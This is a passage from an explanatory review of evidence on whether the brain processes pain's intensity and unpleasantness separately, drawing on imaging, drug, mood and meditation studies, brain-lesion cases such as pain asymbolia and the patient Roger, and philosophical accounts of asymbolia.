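Seven of the 48 regions the team examined predicted the ratings for both capsaicin and chocolate. They included the amygdala, part of the insula and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Within these seven regions, the voxels that predicted valence barely overlapped with those that predicted affective intensity. The insula contributed more to affective intensity, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex more to valence.

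Lee and colleagues use "affective intensity" to mean how strongly pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, not how strong a pain feels. In the two rows for burning, valence and affective intensity are the same number with opposite signs. They can be distinguished only because the experiment also included pleasure. Lee and colleagues therefore separated two aspects of feeling good or bad, which might help to explain how the brain distinguishes suffering from enjoyment, but they did not separate pain intensity from pain unpleasantness.

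The predictions were also weak. In a second group of 62 people, the average correlation within a person was 0.16 for affective intensity and 0.10 for valence, and the models explained about 3% and 1% of the variation. Models trained on the other 41 regions predicted affective intensity almost as well as those trained on the original seven. For valence, the correlation fell from 0.11 to 0.07 and was no longer significant, but this difference is too small to show that the original seven regions predict valence better than the others.

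The midcingulate cortex results bear more directly on the Montreal claim. One part predicted how unpleasant the capsaicin was but did not significantly predict how pleasant the chocolate was. Another part predicted the chocolate ratings but not the capsaicin ratings. The first part may therefore be involved in the unpleasantness of pain, as the Montreal team proposed for the ACC. It may also track how strongly the mouth burned. Lee and colleagues asked for only one overall intensity rating after each capsaicin scan, which could not show whether intensity and unpleasantness changed together from moment to moment.

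### Whether the ACC responds to pain or to anything that stands out

Pain is salient, meaning it stands out and attracts attention. If the ACC responds to anything salient, its activity during pain may have little to do with pain or its unpleasantness.

Evidence for this view comes from stimuli that do not hurt. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, cite several studies in which touches, sounds and lights as salient as painful stimuli produced similar brain responses. In their own scans of 399 people, all four kinds of stimulus activated largely the same areas. In *Brain regions preferentially responding to transient and iso-intense painful or tactile stimuli*, activity in the ACC, insula, S1 and S2 tracked how intense a stimulus felt, whether it was painful or tactile. *Cortical Activation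 Changes during Repeated Laser Stimulation* describes an experiment in which Iannetti and colleagues gave three laser pulses in a row. The brain's electrical response shrank over the series, and its size depended more on how salient the pulses were than on how strong they were.

Petre and colleagues mention other researchers who consider the anterior midcingulate cortex "selective for" pain. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which part of the cingulate gyrus responded more to pain than to touch, sound or light. In other work, voxels in the anterior and middle cingulate cortex helped a model distinguish pain from touches that people found equally intense or salient. The laser study also reports pain-specific responses to repeated stimulation of slow C fibres, but these came from the operculum and insula, so they do not establish that the ACC is specific to pain.

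Part of the disagreement is about what "selective" means. A region can respond to pain more reliably than to anything else and still be a poor sign that a person is in pain. Suppose that the ACC is active in 90% of experiments with pain and 40% of experiments without it, and that one experiment in ten involves pain. Out of 1,000 experiments, the ACC would be active in 90 with pain and 360 without it. Pain would therefore be present in only 20% of the experiments that showed ACC activity.

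The two sides may also be describing the ACC at different levels of detail. The ACC as a whole clearly responds to many things, while small parts of it may respond most strongly to pain. The three response patterns that Büchel and colleagues found in the ACC fit this view. There is little evidence to settle the matter, because few studies have compared sensations above and below the pain threshold. *Pain is what you think* (Powers, Koning and colleagues, 2024) reports that the results of those studies conflict.

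Whether the ACC is specific to pain is a different question from whether it represents unpleasantness. An area that represents unpleasantness in general should also respond to a foul smell or a screeching noise, so responding to them does not rule out an affective role. An area could also respond only to pain but track its intensity rather than its unpleasantness.

Salience is a greater problem for the Montreal result because an unpleasant bath is harder to ignore. Suggestions that the heat would be worse may have raised activity in the ACC by making people pay more attention to the heat. *Expectation of pain enhances responses to nonpainful somatosensory stimulation* (2000) reported that a harmless stimulus felt more unpleasant and produced a larger response in the ACC when people expected pain. Here too, the ACC may have responded to the unpleasantness, or the expectation may have made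 people more alert. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing an unpleasant stimulus with a neutral or pleasant one that attracts just as much attention.

### Differences between people

Most of this evidence concerns changes within a person. Activity in a region may rise when someone's pain gets worse, but people with more activity there are not necessarily in more pain than others.

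In *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation*, Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022) tested whether brain activity was related to differences in how intense 101 people rated the same heat. When a 48°C plate touched their skin, each person's average rating fell between 0.07 and 10 on a 10-point scale. The heat activated the usual regions, but the researchers found no region where activity was related to the differences in ratings. The correlation between the NPS's output and people's ratings was 0.002. For a model the team trained on their own data, it was 0.13, which was not significant.

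The scans were sensitive enough to detect other differences. When the heat rose from 47 to 48°C, ratings and NPS output both rose within the same people. When the stimulus was a loud sound instead of heat, people who rated it as louder had more activity in the auditory cortex and the insula. Hoeppli and colleagues concluded that brain activity may be more closely related to nociception than to how much pain one person feels compared with another.

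Another possible explanation is that people use the scale differently, so that one person's 3 is another person's 7. Hoeppli and colleagues thought this unlikely, because people with high and low ratings had similar psychological profiles and differed in how large a change in temperature they needed before their ratings changed. These findings make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out, since nobody can compare two people's pain directly.

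Zhang and colleagues instead blame small samples. Their 399 participants all received laser pulses of the same energy, and those who gave higher average intensity ratings tended to have more activity in S1, S2, the ACC, the insula and the thalamus. The strongest correlations were around 0.4, and most were weaker. The team estimated that reliably detecting half of the related voxels would take about 280 people.

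A rough calculation supports this explanation. Hoeppli and colleagues looked for regions where the relation was at least 3.1 standard errors from zero. A true correlation of 0.2 at some point in the brain would pass this threshold in about 14% of samples of 101 people and about 82% of samples of 399. Finding no relation in single regions is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The NPS result is more informative because it came from a single test, which did not need such a strict threshold. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.20, so a strong relation between NPS output and people's pain is unlikely.

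Zhang found that S1 and the ACC were both related to intensity. This does not support the idea that S1 processes intensity and the ACC processes unpleasantness, but it does not test that idea either, because the analysis did not include unpleasantness. Hoeppli and colleagues collected unpleasantness ratings and found that unpleasantness rose more steeply than intensity as the heat increased, as in the 1983 study of visual analogue scales. But they used only the intensity ratings to look for differences in brain activity between people.

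The location of pain-related activity also varies from person to person. Deak, Stankewitz and colleagues (2025), in *Individual variability in cortical representations of tonic pain*, scanned 38 people four times each while they continuously rated the intensity of heat that rose and fell on the forearm for 20 minutes. Across the group, activity in S2 followed the ratings. But no participant showed the group's pattern, and the relation between pain and activity varied most in the cingulate cortex. Some of the mismatch must be noise, since one person's scans are less precise than an average of 38 people's.

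If the location of unpleasantness in the brain varies between people as much as that of intensity seems to, studies of small groups could easily place it in different parts of the ACC. The peak of ACC activity shifted somewhat between the two Montreal experiments, which tested different people. The shift might then come partly from differences between the participants, and not only from whether the suggestions were about intensity or unpleasantness.

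## Changing one dimension with drugs, attention, mood or meditation

Researchers can also use drugs, smells or meditation to try to change one rating without the other. Unlike hypnotic suggestion, giving someone a drug doesn't involve telling them what to feel. Smells and meditation fall somewhere in between, because people can often guess what the researcher hopes to find.

### What counts as a selective effect

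Many of these experiments found that a treatment lowered unpleasantness more than intensity. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because unpleasantness ratings climb more steeply. In the 1983 study of visual analogue scales, average unpleasantness was proportional to intensity raised to the power of 1.8. By that rule, a treatment that only made the pain feel weaker, as turning down the heat would, should lower unpleasantness by a larger percentage:

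| Fall in intensity | Expected fall in unpleasantness |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 60% |

The figure of 1.8 comes from one experiment with heat and will differ for other kinds of pain and other rating scales. But wherever unpleasantness ratings climb more steeply than intensity ratings, an ordinary painkiller will seem to act especially on unpleasantness even though it doesn't.

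A fall in unpleasantness is stronger evidence of a separate effect on unpleasantness if intensity stays the same. Researchers often claim that intensity stayed the same because its change was not statistically significant, but this shows only that they did not detect a change. They need a confidence interval that excludes a fall in intensity large enough to explain the result. Suppose unpleasantness falls by 17%, which a 10% fall in intensity would explain. If the interval for intensity runs from a 2% fall to a 2% rise, weaker pain can account for at most about 4 of those 17 percentage points. If it runs from a 15% fall to a 5% rise, the change is still not significant, but the drug may only have weakened the pain.

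The opposite result, in which intensity falls and unpleasantness does not, is especially informative because steeper unpleasantness ratings cannot produce it.

### Drugs

Morphine has a reputation for letting patients feel their pain without minding it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discussing the philosopher Nikola Grahek's book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, lists morphine alongside two kinds of brain surgery as a supposed cause of pain that is not unpleasant. Grahek did not accept it as a clear case, and the experiments with opioids mostly support his caution:

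| Drug | Pain | Intensity | Unpleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphine, two lower doses | Heat | No significant change | Fell |
| Morphine, highest dose | Heat | Fell | Fell |
| Fentanyl (1979) | Shocks to a tooth | Fell | No significant change |
| Fentanyl (1986) | Heat | Fell | Fell about equally |
| Fentanyl (1986) | Patients' own back pain | Fell | Fell more |

In *A psychophysical analysis of morphine analgesia*, Price and colleagues (1985) injected morphine intravenously and applied heat of 45 to 51°C for five seconds at a time. Doses of 0.04 and 0.06 mg/kg reliably lowered only the unpleasantness ratings, whereas 0.08 mg/kg lowered both unpleasantness and intensity. Price and colleagues suggested that the lower doses might act on brain regions involved in emotion and motivation. The steeper unpleasantness scale would produce the same pattern, though. A small dose might lower intensity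 by too little to detect and unpleasantness by just enough, and a larger dose would make both changes detectable.

Morphine was also especially effective at reducing how much the second, dull pain builds up when intense stimuli come more than about once every three seconds. Researchers usually attribute this build-up to neurons in the spinal cord, so morphine probably weakened the signal before it reached the brain.

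Fentanyl, a stronger opioid, gave the opposite result in 1979. Richard Gracely and colleagues gave it to people receiving painful electric shocks to a tooth. The participants described the pain using separate lists of words for intensity and unpleasantness. The Office of NIH History summarises the finding as a drop in perceived intensity that was independent of the pain's affective quality. This contradicts the common belief about opioids. It is also hard to reconcile with the successive-stage model, in which unpleasantness should fall with intensity unless something else makes the pain more unpleasant. The drug's side effects may have done so, or the unpleasantness words may not have been sensitive enough to show the change.

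In 1986, researchers gave fentanyl to patients with low back pain and had them rate their back pain and experimental heat pain on visual analogue scales. Fentanyl lowered the intensity of the two pains by similar amounts. The unpleasantness of the heat fell about as much as its intensity, but the unpleasantness of the back pain fell more than its intensity. The same patients rated both pains on the same scales with the same drug, so the scales are less likely to explain the difference. Back pain causes worries about disability and the future that a few seconds of laboratory heat does not, and fentanyl may have eased those worries too.

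Diazepam is a tranquilliser, so it might reduce mainly the unpleasantness of pain. In 1978 Gracely and colleagues gave 32 people electric shocks to the skin before and after injecting 5 mg of the drug. Each person rated either intensity or unpleasantness, by choosing words and by squeezing a handgrip. Rating only one avoids the bias that Fernandez and Turk found when people rate both together. After diazepam, people chose milder words for unpleasantness, but their words for intensity did not change significantly.

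The handgrip ratings of unpleasantness did not change either. Gracely and colleagues concluded that the words were the better measure, which is plausible, since the handgrip ratings had not distinguished intensity from unpleasantness even before the drug. But diazepam may instead have made people less inclined to choose emotional words without making the shocks less unpleasant, which would produce the same ratings.

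### Cannabis and the cingulate cortex

The most detailed drug evidence concerns delta-9-tetrahydrocannabinol (THC), the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. Lee, Ploner and colleagues (2013), in *Amygdala activity contributes to the dissociative effect of cannabis on pain perception*, analysed data from 12 men who had never used cannabis. Each man had four sessions, two with 15 mg of THC and two with a placebo. In one session of each pair, the researchers applied capsaicin cream to his leg, and in the other they applied an inactive cream. Capsaicin causes lasting burning pain and makes the surrounding skin more sensitive, so that jabs from a thin probe hurt more. The men rated the burning and the jabs in the scanner.

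After capsaicin, THC significantly lowered the unpleasantness of both pains but not their intensity. The team tested each rating separately and did not report whether the two effects differed. From their test statistics, we can estimate that THC lowered the unpleasantness of the burning, which capsaicin had raised by about 4 points under placebo, by about 1 point. We can also estimate that the intensity of the burning changed by about 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.45.

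The statistics do not show whether intensity rose or fell. If it fell, the 95% confidence interval would include a drop of up to about 1.4 points, which could explain the whole drop in unpleasantness. If it rose, THC's effect would look much more selective for unpleasantness. The men's responses also varied a good deal. Among those who found the burning less unpleasant, some rated it less intense too, while others rated it more intense.

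THC also slowed the men's reactions. Lee and Ploner's team argue that sedation cannot explain the relief, because the relief appeared only after capsaicin. This is some evidence against sedation, but untreated skin had no burning to relieve. It is also hard to blind people to a drug that alters the mind, and men who realised they had taken it may have expected to feel less bothered.

The scans fit the Montreal result better than most of the later imaging does. THC reduced the extra response to the jabs in the anterior midcingulate cortex, at the site where, according to Lee, Ploner and colleagues, hypnotic suggestions about unpleasantness had changed activity. THC did not significantly reduce the response in the thalamus, and the visual cortex responded normally to a flickering pattern, so the drug had not dampened every signal in the brain. The agreement is more interesting because a drug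 and a spoken suggestion have little in common. However, THC could also have lowered activity in the cingulate cortex by reducing attention to the jabs.

THC increased the right amygdala's response to the jabs. Men with larger increases reported larger drops in unpleasantness, with a correlation of 0.72. With 12 participants, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.25 to 0.92, so the relation may be strong or fairly weak.

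The team also found that THC reduced functional connectivity between the right amygdala and S1, and that the reduction was larger in men with a bigger difference between the changes in their two ratings (r = 0.64). They ignored the sign of that difference, so a man whose intensity rating fell by 2 points while his unpleasantness rating stayed the same would count just as much as a man with the reverse pattern. The correlation therefore cannot show that weaker connectivity reduces unpleasantness in particular. Ignoring the sign also means that random error in the ratings adds to the apparent separation.

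*Alcohol and cannabis use for pain management*, a review, repeats the finding that THC lowers unpleasantness without changing intensity. It adds that long-term cannabis use reduces the number of cannabinoid receptors in the amygdala, though the effect of this on pain is unknown. Results from a single dose in men new to cannabis may therefore not apply to regular users.

### Attention and mood

Distraction often relieves pain, but a distraction such as an engrossing film can also improve a person's mood. Villemure and Bushnell (2009), in *Mood Influences Supraspinal Pain Processing Separately from Attention*, used smells to separate the effects of mood and attention. In a 2003 experiment, their group gave people painful heat together with a pleasant or unpleasant odour and had them attend to either the heat or the odour. The odour changed people's mood, and the task changed their attention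 without changing their mood or anxiety.

When people focused on the heat, they rated it as clearly more intense and somewhat more unpleasant than when they focused on the odour. When the odour was unpleasant, they rated the heat as more unpleasant, but their intensity ratings did not change.

These ratings come closer to a double dissociation than those from the hypnosis experiments, because attention mainly changed intensity and mood changed unpleasantness. Attention still changed both ratings, as the successive-stage model predicts for anything that makes pain feel stronger. Steeper unpleasantness ratings would not explain attention's larger effect on intensity, because they would have made its effect on unpleasantness larger instead.

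However, a foul smell may have influenced how people rated the heat, much as the glare did in the bright light experiment. The group responds that unpleasantness ratings correlated with mood and not with how pleasant the odour was, which makes it less likely that people were rating the smell itself. But a bad mood can also bias ratings. Someone who feels irritable may rate everything as more unpleasant, and this bias is less likely to affect their answer when they are asked how strong the heat is.

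Other experiments only partly agree:

- Lyu and colleagues, in *Gamma Band Oscillations Reflect Sensory and Affective Dimensions of Pain*, showed people pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures before painful electric shocks. The pictures changed unpleasantness but not intensity.
- Loggia, Mogil and Bushnell, in *Experimentally induced mood changes preferentially affect pain unpleasantness*, claim a larger effect on unpleasantness, which is a weaker claim than an effect on unpleasantness alone. They also point out that most earlier experiments with videos, music or pictures never directly measured mood.
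- In an experiment from 2018, emotional stimuli changed both ratings. Positive ones had more effect on intensity and negative ones more on unpleasantness.
- *Analgesia Is Enhanced by Providing Information regarding Good Outcomes* reports that the smell of lavender lowered both ratings, even in people who had heard nothing about its benefits.

Odours do not always change pain. *Cognitive Facilitation Following Intentional Odor Exposure* describes an experiment by Marchand and Arsenault in which people held a hand in hot water while smelling pleasant, unpleasant or neutral odours. The more pleasant people found an odour, the better their mood, but the odours had no effect on men's pain. The results for attention also vary. In some experiments, attending to another sense lowered pain intensity and unpleasantness together.

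Attention seems to alter processing in S1 and the insula, whereas Villemure and Bushnell linked changes in mood to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area from which the brain can weaken pain signals on their way up. But if a good mood weakens the incoming signal, the pain should also feel less intense, and in their 2003 experiment it did not. Mood might weaken only the signals that go to the medial thalamus and cingulate cortex, or it might act at more than one level.

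Mood may also affect the ACC's response to pain. In a talk transcribed by NCCIH, a US government centre for research on complementary medicine, a speaker from the laboratory Villemure had joined described scans of people given the same painful stimulus in different moods. The ACC responded clearly when people were in a bad mood, but its response was not statistically significant when they were in a good one. As with the two PET experiments, this is weak evidence of a difference, and a bad mood may also make people more watchful.

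Lyu and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp, which shows timing more precisely. They related a late burst of gamma activity to the effect of the pictures on unpleasantness. The editorial *Neuroimaging for the measurement and management of pain* presents an earlier burst as the sensory counterpart. But Lyu and colleagues wrote that the early burst might reflect both dimensions, so they had not found a separate signal for each.

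### Meditation, acceptance and imagery

Mindfulness meditation trains people to notice a sensation without judging it, so it should mainly affect unpleasantness. In 2011 Fadel Zeidan and colleagues taught it to 15 healthy volunteers in four 20-minute sessions and scanned their brains during painful heat stimulation. Meditating lowered unpleasantness ratings by 57% and intensity ratings by 40% compared with resting.

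Meditation could lower unpleasantness more than intensity just by making the pain feel weaker, though researchers often cite the larger fall as a sign that it works especially on unpleasantness. By the 1983 rule, a 40% fall in intensity should by itself lower unpleasantness by about 60%. In a larger experiment in 2015, Zeidan's group reported falls of 27% in intensity and 44% in unpleasantness, where the rule predicts a 43% fall in unpleasantness. The close match is partly luck, because the rule's exponent of 1.8 was measured in other people with another procedure.

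The 2011 scans do not support a simple division between the ACC and S1 either. Meditation reduced the response to heat in S1. People whose intensity ratings fell more had more activity in the ACC and the front of the insula, while people whose unpleasantness ratings fell more had more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and less in the thalamus. The ACC may have been helping to control the pain rather than producing its unpleasantness.

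Acceptance, in which people let a pain be instead of fighting it, has a similar aim. In *Acceptance-Based Emotion Regulation Reduces Subjective and Physiological Pain Responses*, accepting painful heat lowered ratings of both intensity and unpleasantness, with a significantly larger drop in unpleasantness. The researchers tested that difference directly, which many others have not done. They had expected acceptance to change how people respond to pain more than how it feels, so the drop in intensity counts against the simplest version of their theory. They also cite an experiment in which a brief mindfulness exercise lowered unpleasantness more than intensity, but only in people who tend to expect the worst from pain.

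When people try to change a pain as a whole, their ratings of its intensity and unpleasantness change by similar amounts. In *Neurocognitive evidence for mental imagery-driven hypoalgesic and hyperalgesic pain regulation*, using mental imagery to weaken a pain lowered intensity by about 7% and unpleasantness by 6%, and using it to strengthen the pain raised them by 8% and 10%. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, a study of mental strategies for controlling pain, measured only overall pain, partly because an earlier experiment had found a correlation of 0.98 between the two ratings.

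Treating patients seems to separate the two dimensions more cleanly. *Long-Term Outcomes of a Multimodal Day-Clinic Treatment for Chronic Pain* followed patients for a year after a chronic pain programme. At the four follow-up measurements, their affective pain scores had improved by 0.24 to 0.47 standard deviations, and their sensory pain scores by a non-significant 0.03 to 0.10. The lack of change in the sensory scores is fairly well established, because the p-value at one year implies that the true improvement was probably below 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 for affective pain.

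But those scores come from a questionnaire about the qualities of pain, and its affective score, like that of the McGill questionnaire, can improve because a patient is less distressed in general. Drug trials that use such questionnaires have the same problem. *Modulation of Affective and Sensory Qualities of Acute Nociceptive Pain* cites a trial in which an extract of turmeric and *Boswellia* matched paracetamol on sensory pain and did more than eight times better on affective pain, but everyone in that trial knew which treatment they were getting. In the paper's own trial, patients most often chose the affective words "tiring-exhaustive" and "sickening", which may describe how ill or worn out they felt as much as how unpleasant their pain was.

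### The 2019 systematic review

*The sensory and affective components of pain*, a review by Talbot, Madden and colleagues in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, examined whether people can selectively change one dimension of pain by cognitive means. It included only studies whose researchers had set out in advance to change one particular dimension, gave sound theoretical reasons for expecting the change, and tested whether the method worked. Of the 4,270 articles found, 12 met the inclusion criteria. The reviewers also assessed each experiment's rigour.

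Planning ahead matters because, even if a treatment lowers both ratings equally, chance can make only one of the falls statistically significant. Researchers who had made no prediction could then build a theory around that rating.

The reviewers examined the 12 articles and found "no compelling evidence" that people can intentionally and selectively change either dimension by cognitive means. This is a judgement about the quality of the evidence and does not show that such changes are impossible. It concerns methods that work through thought, such as hypnosis and imagery, so it is relevant to Rainville's hypnosis experiments, which tried to change one dimension selectively, but not to the results for fentanyl and THC.

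A convincing test of whether intensity stayed the same would need far more people than most of these experiments had. Suppose researchers want to show that average intensity changed by no more than 3 points out of 100, and the standard deviation of the change between people is 15 points. If the average change is zero, about 96 participants are needed to make the 95% confidence interval narrow enough. With 12, the number in the THC study, the interval extends more than 9 points in each direction.

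## Brain damage that seems to remove one dimension

Brain scans can show that a region becomes more active when pain is more unpleasant, but not whether the pain would still be unpleasant without that region. Strokes, tumours and infections sometimes destroy such regions, and researchers can then test how the patient responds to pain. These cases are better evidence about causes than correlations in scans. But there are few such patients, and their brain damage is rarely confined to one region.

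### Patients who say it hurts but do not mind

Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described pain asymbolia in 1928. Griffith and Kind (2023), in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, quote several early case reports. While an examiner hurt her palm, one patient smiled, said that it hurt, and stretched the hand out further. Another patient, in a 1937 report, said that the stimulus hurt a bit "but it doesn't bother me". The review *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30.

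In the most systematic study, *Asymbolia for pain* (1988), Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda examined six patients with damage to one side of the brain. According to Griffith and Kind, the researchers accepted only patients who were alert and cooperative, had no dementia, confusion or psychiatric history, could perceive pain, and reacted abnormally to it anywhere on the body. They pricked and pinched the patients, squeezed their calves and Achilles tendons, overextended their joints and applied painful heat or cold. They also threatened to slap or punch them and moved needles towards their eyes. The patients hardly flinched and did not complain, and some laughed.

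Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don’t Hurt*, reports that painful stimuli still raised the heart rate of Berthier's patients and made them sweat, as they would in anyone else. In Rainville's second hypnosis experiment, people whose heart rate rose more found the pain more unpleasant. Berthier's patients reported no unpleasantness, so either heart rate is a poor sign of unpleasantness, as Hofbauer's results also suggested, or the patients reacted more than they reported.

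Berthier and colleagues gave three of the patients and five healthy people electric shocks of increasing strength. The shocks started to hurt at an average of 5.1 milliamperes for the patients and 3.9 for the healthy people, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the patients tolerated far stronger shocks. The gap in strength between the first painful shock and the first intolerable one was more than 600% larger for them.

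The usual interpretation, that the patients felt pain normally but did not mind it, is uncertain. Their threshold was about 30% higher, and a comparison of three people with five could easily miss a real difference. Even a normal threshold would show only that pain begins at the usual point. If the pain then grew very slowly as the shocks got stronger, the patients would tolerate strong shocks because those shocks felt weak. Researchers could rule this out only if the patients rated strong shocks about as intense as healthy people do.

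By contrast, two patients in a 1948 report by Rubins and Friedman, cited by Griffith and Kind, said that a pinprick did not hurt even when it drew blood. Of ten patients Schilder and Stengel described in 1931, two remembered that someone had inflicted pain on them but said they had not felt it.

Many patients also had sensory aphasia, a difficulty in understanding language caused by brain damage. In five of Schilder and Stengel's ten patients, the asymbolia cleared up along with the aphasia. A patient who struggles to understand the question "Did that hurt?" may say yes without meaning what the examiner means by "hurt". When the examiner pricked the hand of the patient in the 1928 report, she said that it hurt but that she didn't know what it was, and she touched her chest.

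### Damage to the insula and the cingulate cortex

All six patients in Berthier's study had damage to the insula, four on the left side of the brain and two on the right, but the overall extent of their brain damage varied. Berthier and colleagues proposed that the damage had cut connections between the sensory cortex and the limbic system, an explanation the neurologist Norman Geschwind had suggested in 1965. In his version, damage to the back of the insula interrupts the route from S2 to the amygdala, so the patient feels the stimulus but has no emotional response to it.

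This is awkward for the claim that the ACC produces unpleasantness. In the first Montreal experiment, suggestions about unpleasantness changed activity in the ACC but had no detectable effect on the insula. The ACC also receives pain signals from the medial thalamus by a route that bypasses the insula, so it should still be able to make pain unpleasant when the insula is damaged. The ACC may need input from the insula as well, but unpleasantness would then depend on both regions and the connections between them.

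The case for the insula has its own problems. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, by Justin Feinstein and colleagues, points out that the damage in Berthier's patients often extended into S2, the parietal operculum and the supramarginal gyrus, a nearby part of the parietal lobe. Schilder believed the supramarginal gyrus was the decisive area. Klein and Duval (2023) report in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* that the autopsy of his first patient found her damage centred there.

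Berthier and colleagues also selected their patients for having asymbolia, so their study cannot show how often insula damage causes it. Damage to the same area often has other effects. *Sensory syndromes in parietal stroke* (1993) describes patients whose strokes in the parietal operculum and the back of the insula impaired their sense of touch, pain, temperature and vibration, which is a loss of sensation rather than of unpleasantness. In the studies that Feinstein and colleagues reviewed, damage to one insula made some patients less sensitive to pain and others more sensitive. In some people, damage to the back of the insula and the operculum caused severe lasting pain. Feinstein and colleagues found no study that replicated Berthier's result.

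Another puzzle is that damage to one side of the brain removed reactions on both sides of the body. Pain signals travel mainly to the opposite side of the brain, so a cut connection on the left should mostly affect pain on the right. Perhaps these patients had lost something more general than the link between a sensation and its unpleasantness.

Surgeons have also damaged the cingulate cortex to treat severe chronic pain. After early operations, many patients seemed less distressed but still felt pain. Feinstein and colleagues note that these studies were poorly controlled and did not measure responses to painful stimuli. In a later study, most patients reported mild improvement after a year but still had considerable pain. Only two studies tested a patient's response to painful heat after the operation, and both found that ratings of intensity and unpleasantness had increased. *Pain Perception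 and Modulation*, a 2025 review, still says that ACC damage reduces the affective side of pain and spares the sensory side, which is more definite than these results support.

### Unpleasantness without a recognisable pain

*Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (Ploner, Freund and Schnitzler, 1999) describes what looks like the reverse of asymbolia. A 57-year-old man had a stroke on the right side of the brain that affected S1 and S2. When the researchers applied painful laser pulses to his left hand, he felt something unpleasant but could not describe it as pain or say where it was.

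He had also lost first pain, the initial quick prick. Ploner and colleagues concluded that first pain and the sensory-discriminative dimension depend on the lateral system. The patient could still feel unpleasantness, which suggests that signals still reached other regions, perhaps through the medial system.

Ploner and colleagues timed his responses by asking him to lift the index finger of the unstimulated hand as soon as he felt anything. The stroke had impaired his sense of his left index finger's position, so he could not place it correctly in the sensor. They therefore had response times only for pulses to the affected left hand, and none from his healthy side for comparison.

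Together, asymbolia and Ploner's case would form a double dissociation. Asymbolia alone could be explained without separate mechanisms for the two dimensions. If the brain needed more intact tissue to make pain unpleasant than to detect it, moderate damage could remove only the unpleasantness, while severe damage removed both. But that would not explain how someone could lose the sensation and keep the unpleasantness, as Ploner's patient appears to have done.

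There are two reasons to doubt this. First, the man may have had a badly localised pain that he could not name, as people sometimes do with pain from an internal organ. Second, being unable to locate a pain or identify its quality is different from losing its intensity, since a person can have a strong pain without knowing where it comes from. The case is therefore better evidence that S1 and S2 help people locate and identify pain than that they produce its intensity. Because the stroke affected both regions, the case cannot show what either contributes alone.

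*Pain behavior without pain sensation* (Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues, 2020) describes four people with epilepsy who behaved as if in pain during seizures but did not report feeling any. The seizures may have triggered the movements directly, without any unpleasant feeling. If pain behaviour can occur without unpleasantness, a lack of pain behaviour is also uncertain evidence that unpleasantness is missing. Patients with pain asymbolia might fail to pull away partly because of damage to the systems that prepare movements.

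### A patient with almost no insula, ACC or amygdala

Feinstein and colleagues studied Roger, who developed a brain infection at 28 that destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his ACC and all of his amygdala, on both sides. It left him with severe amnesia, but his intelligence, language and attention were normal. If those regions were necessary for pain to be unpleasant, he should have found pain much less unpleasant or not unpleasant at all.

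When Roger was 55, the team had him put one hand in water at 0°C on four days. Before each test, he put the same hand in comfortably warm water. A curtain hid the tanks, and nobody told him which temperature to expect. He rated intensity continuously in two of the cold tests, once with each hand, and unpleasantness in the other two. Because of his amnesia, the team repeated the instructions every 30 seconds.

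Roger's ratings reached 10 out of 10 in three of the cold tests and 8.7 in the fourth. In the warm water they stayed at or near zero. In the cold water he also grimaced, cried out, and had a faster heart rate. He understood the difference between the two scales. When asked for something painful that didn't bother him, he named the finger pricks he had to do for blood tests because he was diabetic.

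Feinstein and colleagues suggested that Roger's pain was excessive and that the missing regions normally help restrain pain. His behaviour is only weak evidence for this. He kept his hand in the cold water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men, but those men varied so much that he was less than one standard deviation below their average. They were also younger, averaging 29 years old. His cries were unusually loud and frequent, but he may have been less inhibited about expressing pain than other people. His ratings can't show whether he felt one dimension more than the other, because both were at or near the top of the scale.

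Roger's case is much stronger evidence that the missing regions are not necessary for unpleasant pain, because a single clear case of someone finding pain unpleasant without a region is enough to show that the region is not necessary. The main uncertainty is how much of these regions was missing. A small piece of Roger's left insula remained, but earlier scans suggested it was disconnected from the rest of the brain. Some cortex just above the left ACC also survived, and partly overlaps an area that pain activates in healthy people.

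The case does not show what the missing regions do in a healthy brain. Several regions may contribute to unpleasantness, with the remaining ones able to take over when others are damaged. Roger's brain also had 27 years to reorganise. Feinstein and colleagues suspect that it did, and argue that recovery itself shows that the damaged regions were not necessary. They are right that a human brain can produce unpleasantness without those regions. But the Montreal team was studying how healthy brains normally produce it, and a brain that has reorganised is a poor guide to that.

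The time since the damage may also explain why Berthier's patients lacked normal reactions after damage to one side, while Roger reacted strongly after damage to both. Berthier and colleagues saw the patients soon after their strokes. A recent stroke can disturb undamaged areas connected to the damaged one, and some of those areas may later recover. Examining the same patients repeatedly, from the first weeks to several years later, would show whether asymbolia usually fades.

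If a brain region is necessary for pain to be unpleasant, losing it must always remove the unpleasantness. Roger lost his insula and ACC but still found pain unpleasant. The insula damage in all six of Berthier's patients therefore does not show that the insula is necessary. Their asymbolia may have come from damage to neighbouring tissue or to fibres passing through the area, or from a combination of injuries that Roger did not have.

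### What asymbolia removes, according to Grahek, Klein and Bain

Philosophers have used asymbolia to argue about what pain is made of. Nikola Grahek, Colin Klein and David Bain all think that the patients feel pain, but disagree about what they have lost. Their accounts make different predictions about threats that do not hurt, or do not hurt yet:

| Account | What the patient has lost | Is the pain unpleasant? | Response to a threat |
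|---|---|---|---|
| Grahek | The unpleasant, motivating part of pain | No | Normal |
| Klein | The capacity to care about the body | Yes, as Bain reads Klein | None |
| Bain | The same capacity, and with it the unpleasantness | No | None |

Grahek's account is closest to Melzack and Casey's model. He thought pain has sensory and affective parts and that brain damage can remove the affective part, leaving "pain without painfulness". This would explain why patients say something hurts but smile and do not pull away.

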